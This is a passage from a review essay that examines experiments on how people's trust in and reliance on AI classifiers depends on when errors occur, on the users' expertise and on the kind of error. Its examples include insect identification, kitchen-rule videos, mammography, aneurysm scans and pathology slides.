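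Failures, by contrast, lowered trust more when trust was already high, according to a model of trust that Chen and colleagues fitted to separate data in which the robot sometimes dropped things. They infer that, to keep trust high, a robot should take its risks early, before there is much trust to lose. This is consistent with the low trust that followed a severe false alarm on the last image. However, an event that changes trust more at first may not have a larger effect on trust at the end.

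### Severe errors and easy tasks

In the false-alarm experiment, severity meant how serious other people thought the mistake was. People may also judge an error by how easy the task was. Nobody rated the errors in the insect experiment for severity or for how easy the task was, so the two orders may have placed worse errors at different points within the run of wrong labels.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of task difficulty using a tool that draws diagrams. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple to complex. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents each time it succeeded, so a higher bid implies more confidence in the tool.

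The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones, because earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate when it fails on easy tasks. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Participants' questionnaire answers about how useful they expected AI to be for them did differ (p = 0.036). Bids after five errors also differed among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but that comparison was exploratory. Easy errors may damage people's opinion of a tool somewhat more than they reduce its use.

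The experiment also varied order, as a by-product. Some participants saw the simplest diagrams first and others the most complex, so the errors fell early for some and late for others. The paper compares easy errors with hard ones, but the data are public, so someone could also compare early errors with late ones. That comparison might show little, because participants saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid and so didn't need to remember the order of those results.

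### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The table sets the three image experiments beside the insect experiment.

| | Insect experiment | Freel and colleagues | Pesenti and colleagues, first experiment | Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 with a year or more of entomology coursework, 56 novices | 364 lay users | 359 lay users | 153 lay users |
| Visibility of errors | Depended on knowledge; no answers given | Correct label shown after each image | Fairly clear on easy images, doubtful on hard ones | Obvious |
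| Early-error order | First 21 of 40 images wrong | First of 14 images wrong | 75% of errors in first half | 50% of errors in first third |
| Late-error order | Last 21 of 40 images wrong | Last of 14 images wrong | 25% of errors in first half | 17% of errors in first third |
| Severity | Not rated | Severe or mild | Box partly or wholly off the face | Not rated |
| When trust was measured | Eight times, and at the end | At the end | At the end | At the end |
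| Result | Early errors lowered experienced participants' average trust; no detectable effect on novices | Severe errors possibly worse when late; no sign of an effect for mild ones | No effect on trust; slightly less agreement with wrong boxes after early errors | No significant effect on trust |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from when the researchers measured trust. The biggest effect in the insect experiment was on the average of eight ratings, which would differ between the orders even for an unbiased observer. The other three experiments measured trust only at the end, so the fair comparison is with the insect experiment's final questionnaire. The next table shows the differences in final trust, in standard deviations. A positive number means trust ended higher when the errors came late, as a primacy effect would predict. The estimates assume groups of roughly equal size. The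 table leaves out Honeycutt and colleagues, who report their trust averages only in a graph.

| | Final trust: late errors minus early errors | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, experienced participants | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.2 |
| Insects, novices | +0.1 | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| Blurred faces | +0.1 | −0.2 to +0.3 |
| One mild false alarm | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| One severe false alarm | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0.0 |

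Most of these ranges overlap. The only clear difference is between the estimates for experienced participants in the insect study and for people who saw one severe false alarm, and both estimates are imprecise.

The number of errors may explain that disagreement. People may stop trusting a classifier that fails 21 times in a row but forgive one that fails once and then works. A single failure at the end breaks a perfect record and is still fresh in participants' memory when they fill out the questionnaire. None of these studies varied the length of the opening run of errors while keeping the task and the total number of errors the same.

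A direct test of error severity suggests that timing matters more for severe errors than for mild ones, but the evidence is weak when the analysis excludes the groups that saw no errors. Participants saw at most one error each, so it is unknown whether a severe error would stand out in the same way among many others.

The comparison of easy and hard blurred faces partly tested whether early errors matter more when people are unsure which outputs are wrong. The only trace of a primacy effect appeared with the hard faces. A fuller test would show people the same sequence with and without the correct answers. If early errors reduce trust by changing how people interpret outputs they are unsure about, showing the answers should remove the effect.

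The participants' knowledge remains the largest untested difference. None of the other three image experiments tested people with special training on pictures that require it, so none repeated the insect experiment's main comparison. The face experiments show that seeing errors isn't enough to cause a large order effect, at least with milder contrasts. But entomology students differ from lay users in more than their ability to spot a wrong label. They may hold a classifier to the standard of their own field, and so be less forgiving of a run of bad mistakes at the start.

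## Do early successes lead people to accept later mistakes?

Early successes could make people too lenient on a classifier, just as early errors might make them too harsh. The insect experiment couldn't test this, because its participants never had to act on a label. Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment in which people did a task they could get wrong.

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which university students used a video-recognition tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. Some students saw the tool's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) gives a short account of the same experiment, and Nourani and colleagues published the results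 again in 2022, so the three papers count as one piece of evidence.

### Checking the rules of a kitchen

The tool was a real trained classifier that recognised actions, objects and places in cooking videos. A participant might search for "peel", "onion" and "any location". The tool then divided 30 videos by whether it had found that activity, and the participant could watch any of them to check.

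Participants answered yes or no to whether the staff had followed each of nine rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules concerned things the tool recognised well, with an accuracy above 92% for each. Another four concerned things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. For these, it tended to list videos that didn't belong or leave out the video that showed someone breaking the rule. The ninth rule, about washing hands, always came in the middle and served as an attention check.

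The researchers recruited 116 students and excluded six who failed the check. Of the remaining 110 students, 57 had the four strong rules at the top of their list and 53 had the four weak ones there. Participants could take the rules in any order, but people in pilot tests had worked from the top down. About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results.

Afterwards, participants estimated how accurately the tool detected nine items, four that it detected well and five that it detected poorly. They also predicted whether it would match particular video frames to particular searches. The table shows the F values converted into standard deviations, as for the insect experiment. Each converted value has a margin of error of about 0.4.

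| Measure | F(1,106) for order | Strengths-first minus weaknesses-first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules judged wrongly | 6.55 | +0.5 |
| Estimated accuracy on the tool's strengths | 6.24 | +0.5 |
| Confidence in those estimates | 3.94 | +0.4 |

People who saw the system's strengths first made more errors. The papers don't report the number of errors, but a rough estimate of the difference is a little over half a rule per person. This assumes that people got between a fifth and a half of the eight main rules wrong, and that their errors were independent.

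### Better understanding or just a better opinion?

Nourani and colleagues conclude that the strengths-first group understood the tool better but relied on it too much, while the weaknesses-first group underrated it and relied more on themselves. The finding about better understanding is based on participants' estimates of the tool's accuracy on its four strengths. The tool was more than 92% accurate on each, so almost any increase in a low estimate brought it closer to the truth. Someone who assumed the tool was 95% accurate on everything would have scored almost perfectly on these four.

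The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates for the tool's weaknesses, and neither was better at predicting what the tool would do with a given frame. Better understanding should also have shown up in both of these measures. The researchers suggest that many weaknesses were hard to discover, because finding a video the tool had missed meant looking through a long list of non-matches. Participants also estimated the tool's overall accuracy, which could have shown whether the strengths-first group simply thought more highly of it, but the papers report no results for that question.

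The evidence for over-reliance is also indirect. Nobody recorded whether participants accepted a particular wrong result, and the groups did not differ significantly in the time they took or the number of searches they ran. If early successes made people lenient, the extra errors should be concentrated in the four weak rules, which the group with early successes met last. But tiredness would produce the same pattern, since this group reached the hardest rules at the end of an online task of about 20 minutes. The analysis combines all the rules, and counting errors separately for each would test whether the extra errors came from the weak ones. Separating leniency from tiredness would also require records of which videos people watched.

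Over-reliance is still a reasonable interpretation. Someone who has just seen the tool handle four rules well has good reason to trust it on the fifth, so over-reliance wouldn't require a lasting first impression.

### What the explanations changed

The explanations showed which parts of a video the tool had used, the three activities it rated most likely in those parts, and its confidence in each item. They had no significant effect on errors or the accuracy estimates, and did not detectably change the effect of order on errors.

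People with explanations ran fewer searches per rule but reached similar accuracy. In the 2022 paper, Nourani and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that explanations made these people more efficient. People with explanations were also more confident in their predictions of the tool's behaviour, although predictions were right 60% of the time with or without explanations. The increase in confidence was clearest in the more sceptical group, those who had met the tool's weaknesses first.

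The strengths-first group reported using the explanations more, which the researchers take as a further sign of reliance. This result is weaker than it seems because only 54 people saw explanations, and the analysis treats their ratings of the three kinds of explanation as 162 separate observations. If people who used one kind also tended to use the others, the test overstates the evidence.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that explanations such as heatmaps and case details did not overcome the influence of wrong suggestions on radiologists either.

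### Radiologists after ten correct suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study of professionals. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

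The table's accuracy figures come from the paper's abstract, and the group sizes and average experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Experience with mammograms | Readers | Right when suggestion was correct | Right when suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (5 months) | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
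| Moderate (13 months) | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (129.6 months) | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers chose the right category two or three times on average, and very experienced readers five or six times. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the two more experienced groups to follow a suggestion that was too high. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch calls it surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

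Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the number of errors caused by the wrong suggestions can only be estimated. In a simple model, a reader adopts the suggestion in a fixed share of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the two sets of mammograms are equally hard, that share equals the difference in the last column. Inexperienced readers would then have adopted the suggestion in 60% of cases and been right in 49% of the others. Very experienced readers would have adopted it in 37% of cases and been right in 72% of the others.

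If those estimates are roughly correct, the inexperienced readers had reason to defer, since 70% of the last 40 suggestions were correct. They would have scored 70% on those mammograms by accepting everything, compared with about 62% at the accuracy rates in the table. Their over-reliance was severe, but they also gave the wrong category for a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions. (A count of right answers ignores the fact that some mistakes are much worse for a patient than others.)

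*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the first ten cases served to establish the system's credibility. This may have worked, since Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10, although it was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. But those readers may also not have noticed many of the errors, in which case they would have rated the system highly however it started.

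Dratsch and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because every radiologist began with the same ten correct suggestions. The radiologists often followed wrong advice after this start, but the experiment does not show that they did so because of it. Testing the effect of order would require a second group that saw the wrong suggestions first, or at least one that skipped the first ten. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

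### When doctors see the two orders

An older experiment without AI did vary the order. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 hospital residents eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. The residents had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half saw four correct suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected residents who saw the correct suggestions first to accept more of the wrong ones.

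| | Correct suggestions first | Wrong suggestions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 80% | 79% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 37% | 46% |

Residents who began with correct suggestions accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. The difference is compatible with chance, but it makes a large effect in the expected direction unlikely. The 95% range runs from 25 points fewer acceptances to about 7 points more. (The paper's discussion says that residents accepted 52% of the wrong diagnoses overall, but the average scores imply 41%.)

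Van den Berge and colleagues acknowledge that four cases may have been too few to establish a reputation. The residents also disagreed with a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they may not have seen the early suggestions as accurate. The instructions asked only whether they agreed with each diagnosis, so they may not have thought of the suggestions as coming from a single adviser with a track record.

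People do respond to a good record when they can see it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the right answer after each conversation with an AI assistant, which sometimes argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. Students' confidence then moved towards the false answer by an estimated 46 points if the assistant had been right in all four earlier conversations (24 students), and by 23 points if it had been right in only two (21 students). Across all the fifth conversations, including those where the assistant argued for the truth, the gap was 14 points (p = 0.026).

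This comparison concerns how many successes people saw, not whether they came early. It also doesn't show that successes increased trust. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Early successes may therefore cause over-reliance mainly by giving people no reason to become more careful.

### How a good start can inform and mislead at once

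A user with a favourable opinion of a tool can judge its strengths more accurately and still accept more of its mistakes. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time about carrots and 40% of the time about pineapples. One user, who saw it do well early on, expects it to be right 90% of the time on everything and checks 30% of its results. Another, who saw it do badly early on, expects 50% and checks 80%. If both choose which results to check at random and notice four out of five errors in those results, the first user accepts 76% of the tool's errors and the second accepts 36%.

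| | Good start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for carrots (true accuracy 95%) | 5 points too low | 45 points too low |
| Estimate for pineapples (true accuracy 40%) | 50 points too high | 10 points too high |
| Wrong results accepted | 76% | 36% |

The user with the good start knows more about carrots and accepts twice as many errors. Neither user has learned that the tool is good at one thing and bad at the other, so each trusts it equally on both.

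Whether the extra trust does harm depends on how often the tool is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates this trade-off, although it varied the interface rather than the order of successes and errors. With a richer interface, people followed 77.4% of correct advice, up from 67.8%, but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%. They became more willing to follow the advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, they still handled about 5 more cases in 100 correctly. The same shift would have done net harm if the advice had been right less than 47% of the time. In the kitchen study, half of the main rules targeted the tool's weaknesses, so leniency was unusually harmful.

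### Can early successes support calibration and still cause over-reliance?

Nourani and colleagues earlier concluded from the insect experiment that early correct predictions help experienced users calibrate their trust, which fell as errors appeared. The kitchen result does not necessarily contradict this, though it seems to, because users can adjust their trust exactly as the evidence warrants and still accept many errors.

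Suppose a user knows nothing about insects but learns after each of the 40 insect labels whether it was right. She accepts a label whenever she thinks the classifier is at least 50% likely to be right. The table applies the two updating rules from the earlier discussion of ordinary learning, one that weighs all labels equally and one that gives older labels less weight.

| | Equal weights, correct-first | Equal weights, wrong-first | Fading evidence, correct-first | Fading evidence, wrong-first |
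|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, of 19 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 12 |
| Wrong labels accepted, of 21 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

When she weights all the evidence equally, her final estimate is almost exactly right in either order, and she makes 20 good decisions out of 40. But nearly all her mistakes are over-reliance when the correct predictions come first and under-reliance when the wrong ones do. A drop in trust protects a user only from errors that come after it. If she gives older evidence less weight, she makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the difference between the two orders remains.

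This user always learns whether the tool was right, but participants in the kitchen had to look for errors, and people who trust a tool have less reason to look. In the carrot example, the user with the good start would notice only 24% of the tool's errors about pineapples, so the tool would seem to her to be right 86% of the time, close to the 90% she expected. The more suspicious user would notice 64% of the errors, and the tool would seem right 62% of the time. An entomology student in the insect experiment, however, could spot a bad label without extra work. A good start is more likely to lead to calibrated trust when errors are that easy to see, but if finding them takes effort, the trust it creates can keep the user from discovering that the tool has begun to fail.

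## Does expertise protect people from a classifier's wrong advice?

In most experiments, experts give more right answers than novices after wrong advice. This doesn't show that they are better at resisting it, because they also give more right answers without any advice. Wrong advice should still mislead experts less, since they can often find a classifier's errors with less effort, but testing this requires measuring how well people read images separately from how readily they give up their own readings.

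### Better readers or more independent ones?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays, each shown with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were not, and the researchers chose at random which X-rays got the inaccurate ones. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

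The doctors rated the quality of the advice as well as making a diagnosis. Radiologists seemed better at recognising bad advice, rating it 1.00 point lower than good advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.40 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice 0.53 points lower when they thought it came from an AI system. Yet they still followed AI advice, and the supposed source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses.

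The table shows how often the doctors' diagnoses were right. The accuracy figures are calculated from the reported differences and the shares of doctors who correctly diagnosed both or neither of the two cases that came with wrong advice.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right with accurate advice | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Right with inaccurate advice | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Difference | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
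| Wrong on both badly advised cases | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both badly advised cases | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians with both good and bad advice, but bad advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. If doctors adopt a fixed share of the advice, as in the earlier estimate for mammograms, radiologists adopted it in 40% of cases and were right in 84% of the rest. The other physicians adopted it in about 38% of cases and were right in 60% of the rest. Under this assumption, the radiologists' advantage comes entirely from reading X-rays better, not from deferring less.

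Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases with wrong advice wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show a lasting trait. If every radiologist had been 49.6% likely to err on each case, 25% would have got both wrong by chance. The same calculation with the other physicians' error rate gives 39%. The observed shares are only about three percentage points higher.

A stricter test records people's answers before they see the advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students. Participants looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They answered first without help, again after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing a trained classifier's label and confidence score. The classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and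 participants never learned the true answers.

| | Students, before and after advice | Radiographers, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 44.3% → 57.3% (+13.0) | 50.5% → 65.2% (+14.7) |
| Classifier wrong | 59.0% → 49.4% (−9.6) | 68.6% → 64.3% (−4.3) |

Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by more than twice as much as it lowered the qualified radiographers', while right advice helped both groups about equally. This is consistent with the radiographers being better at telling good advice from bad.

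The evidence is thin, however. Each participant saw only three examinations, so the final accuracy figures for wrong advice are based on 53 answers from students and 39 from radiographers. Those figures are averages across examinations. If all the answers are pooled, accuracy falls by about 6 and 4 points, so the groups differ little. Participants also gave their first answers for single images and their last answers for whole examinations, so part of each change may be unrelated to the advice. Both groups read the X-rays poorly, perhaps because 43% of participants used a phone.

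Filippo Pesapane and colleagues found a similar, equally uncertain difference in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026). The details come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's recommendations by one category, a change small enough to seem plausible. When readers gave their own opinion before seeing the recommendation, the least experienced pair wrongly revised it in 38.3% of the altered cases and the most experienced pair in 28.3%. When the recommendation came first, these two pairs followed it in 41.7% and 30.0% of cases, respectively.

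Each of these percentages is based on 60 readings by two people. The first gap is therefore 23 errors versus 17, a difference that one unusually independent radiologist could account for.

Heatmaps roughly halved the errors, and the least experienced pair benefited most. This conflicts with Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' earlier finding that heatmaps did not protect radiologists. But readers saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand but used heatmaps from the real system. A mismatch between the two could have revealed the error, which might not happen when the system itself makes the mistake.

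### False alarms and missed findings

Expertise seems to protect people much better when a disease classifier flags something harmless than when it misses something dangerous.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine readers to check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel that can burst. Three were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each reader saw every scan with and without a commercial detection program, at least four weeks apart. On ten scans, the program had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

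| | Residents | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without the program | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Harmless spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, with the program | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Aneurysms found, without the program | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Aneurysms found, with the program | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Without the program, residents dismissed the harmless spots as often as the neuroradiologists did. When the program flagged those spots, the residents became much less sure and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans, up from 9. The neuroradiologists' ratings did not change significantly.

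The groups may have given the same first answer for different reasons. A neuroradiologist who recognises a vessel loop has grounds for rejecting a flag. A resident may have called the spot clear because she noticed nothing unusual, and she then has to explain why the program flagged it. Residents were also right to take the program seriously, since they missed almost a third of the aneurysms on their own.

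Experience protected readers less when the AI missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the system missed a cancer in 14 and wrongly flagged a region in another 14.

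On the 14 cancers the AI system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. On the 14 false alarms, their median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an account of the team's full July 2026 paper, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region without AI. Only two did so with it, although the system had flagged three regions.

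The type of error could explain this contrast. A flag shows the reader where to look, and she can use her training to judge what is there. When there is no flag, she must search the whole image as she would without the system. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since readers fixated on fewer points per second when the system had missed a cancer (0.44 against 0.47). But a reduction of about 6% seems too small to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the system had not flagged them.

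Both results could also have arisen because readers became less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read the mammograms without AI first, and no group read them twice without it, so the experiment can't rule this out. The experiment also included no novices, so it shows that experienced readers are vulnerable but not whether they are less vulnerable than beginners.

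Long experience with a good system might even make things worse. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) quotes an editorial on the full paper in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a system performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The readers in this experiment had used AI only a little, so it didn't test that possibility.

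### When experts reject good advice

Someone who trusts her own reading is protected from a classifier's errors but may also ignore its corrections. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, looked for both effects among 22 endoscopists, of whom they classed only four as experts. The doctors watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and may become cancerous. They decided whether each video showed cancer or its early stages, first alone and then with an AI system that was right about 85% of the time. (Other videos came in the reverse order, with the AI system's help first.)

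The paper gives the number of decisions of each kind, which makes it possible to calculate how each group responded to the same situation.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 509 of 752 (68%) | 201 of 282 (71%) |
| Started wrong and accepted correct advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Started right and switched, although the advice agreed with them | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
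| Started right and switched after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Right after advice | 562 of 752 (75%) | 208 of 282 (74%) |

Experts gave up right answers after wrong advice as often as non-experts did. Experts also kept more of their wrong answers when the advice was correct, so their small lead over non-experts disappeared. Both groups would have done better if they had always accepted the classifier's advice.

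Roser and colleagues report that when the advice was correct, experts were significantly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, and non-experts were significantly more likely to correct a wrong answer. Both results have a p value of 0.042 and seem to come from one test of the 97 changes that doctors made when the advice was correct. Among experts, 5 of 21 changes went from right to wrong, compared with 6 of 76 among non-experts. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p value of about 0.056. This test still assumes that the decisions were independent, although a few doctors made all of them.

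The paper attributes these changes to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice. That plausibly explains why a doctor would keep a wrong answer, but it is an odd explanation for abandoning an answer that matches the machine's advice. The doctors watched the videos a second time, and some may simply have interpreted them differently. When the researchers asked why they had disregarded the AI system, doctors often could not give a specific reason and said that it "did not feel right".

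The evidence that experts resist correct advice is only suggestive. When the advice was correct, experts kept 72% of their initial wrong answers and lay users kept 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups ended with a wrong answer in about 19% of all cases where the advice was correct, because experts were initially wrong slightly less often.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) set out to study over-reliance in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, but they too found that people ignored correct advice. Eight pathologists classified 115 slides of throat tissue with and without an AI system, at least two weeks apart. Three specialised in the head and neck, and the least experienced had only recently qualified. The slides ranged from healthy tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may turn into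 cancer) to invasive cancer. For each slide, the system gave a label, a heatmap and a confidence score marked as high or low.

The pathologists read slides with invasive cancer 312 times with the system's help and missed the cancer 35 times. The system had also missed it in 19 of those 35 readings. The pathologist had recognised the cancer without help in only five of the 19, so those five are the only clear signs that the advice did harm, and even they may partly reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings. In another 15 readings, the system correctly identified cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia. The pathologists therefore missed about three times as many cancers by rejecting correct advice as by abandoning a correct diagnosis.

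Experience seems to have affected how serious the shared mistakes were. One specialist accepted a label of high-grade dysplasia on a slide with cancer, and another rejected a label of low-grade dysplasia but changed it only to high-grade. By contrast, a recently qualified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted labels of low-grade dysplasia or healthy tissue. The system had marked all these wrong labels as low-confidence, and Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists did not take the warning into account. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is based on only a handful of slides and four readers.

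The system did much more good than harm. The pathologists found 88.8% of the cancers with its help and 82.7% without it, a difference of about 19 cancers.

### Do experts learn that a classifier is unreliable?

All these experiments examine how people respond to advice on particular cases. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors revise their opinion of a classifier as evidence against it accumulates. The classifier labelled patients rather than images. The researchers told the doctors that an AI system had labelled each patient as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug, but the labels were meaningless.

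Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, 30 with each label, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

At the end, doctors rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each kind of patient. The researchers defined the right answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

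| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors treated far more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and after 60 outcomes they still thought the drug worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, doctors afterwards rated the system's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5.

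In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the false labels look more accurate. Because the doctors treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who compared only the overall recovery rates would have seen apparent support for the labels. To see that they were false, she had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients.

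That can't explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of patients in each group recovered whatever the doctors did, yet the effectiveness ratings differed by about 20 points. Some doctors may have misunderstood the question, since the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. If they were reporting that percentage instead of the drug's benefit, they didn't necessarily believe that a useless drug worked. But they should then have given about 70 for both kinds of patient.

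This is a harder learning problem than the insect task. An entomologist can recognise a single wrong label, but a patient labelled "less sensitive" may recover even if the label is right. The doctors also couldn't use their medical knowledge, because the researchers had invented both the disease and the drug. The experiment therefore shows how doctors learn when their expertise can't help them detect errors. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible in an unfamiliar situation, particularly for doctors trained to follow established classifications.

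An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public. The new experiments had no lay group, so they can't show whether doctors learn faster or slower than other people. They do show that years of medical practice (an average of 13 and 11 in the two experiments) don't by themselves make people good at noticing that a classifier's labels are meaningless.

### Detection, starting trust and confidence

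Expertise could change how people respond to wrong advice in at least three ways. Experts may detect more errors, trust the classifier less before seeing any outputs, and have more confidence in their own answers. Detecting errors helps people reject wrong advice while still benefiting from correct advice, whereas distrust and self-confidence make them more likely to reject both.

An experiment outside imaging shows that people with training can resist advice more without being better at the task. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged one set of 20 examples without help and four sets with advice from a language model that was right on 16 of the 20. The explanations given with the advice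 differed across the four sets, and the table averages the results across them.

| Judgements that were wrong | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, examples the AI got wrong | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong advice | 70% | 80% |
| No advice, examples the AI got right | 25% | 22% |
| Correct advice | 18% | 11% |

Without advice, the groups were about equally accurate. With advice, the online participants followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The paper reports higher over-reliance for them (74% against 66%) and lower under-reliance (13.1% against 19.5%), but these averages include the examples that participants judged without advice. Because the advice was mostly right, the online participants were more accurate overall, at 75% against 71%.

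The tutors were no better at judging the examples on their own, so a better ability to spot wrong advice can't easily explain why they resisted it. Greater confidence or lower trust could explain it, but the researchers measured neither. The groups also differed in age, with the tutors averaging 22 and the online participants 39, and people on a paid research panel may have their own habits of following advice.

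Before seeing any outputs, students in Rainey and colleagues' study rated their trust in the AI system at 4.1 out of 5 and qualified radiographers rated theirs at 3.9, a difference small enough to be chance. Ratings given after each examination averaged 3.5 for students and 3.0 for radiographers, so the radiographers' greater scepticism seems to have developed mainly as they used the classifier. Participants never learned the right answers, so their trust must have fallen because of what they thought they saw. The radiographers' larger fall could mean that they were better at detecting the classifier's errors. It could also mean that they were more confident, since a radiographer who is sure of her own reading will take any disagreement as the classifier's mistake. At the end of the session, the gap between the groups was again only 0.2 points, although some participants had dropped out by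 then.

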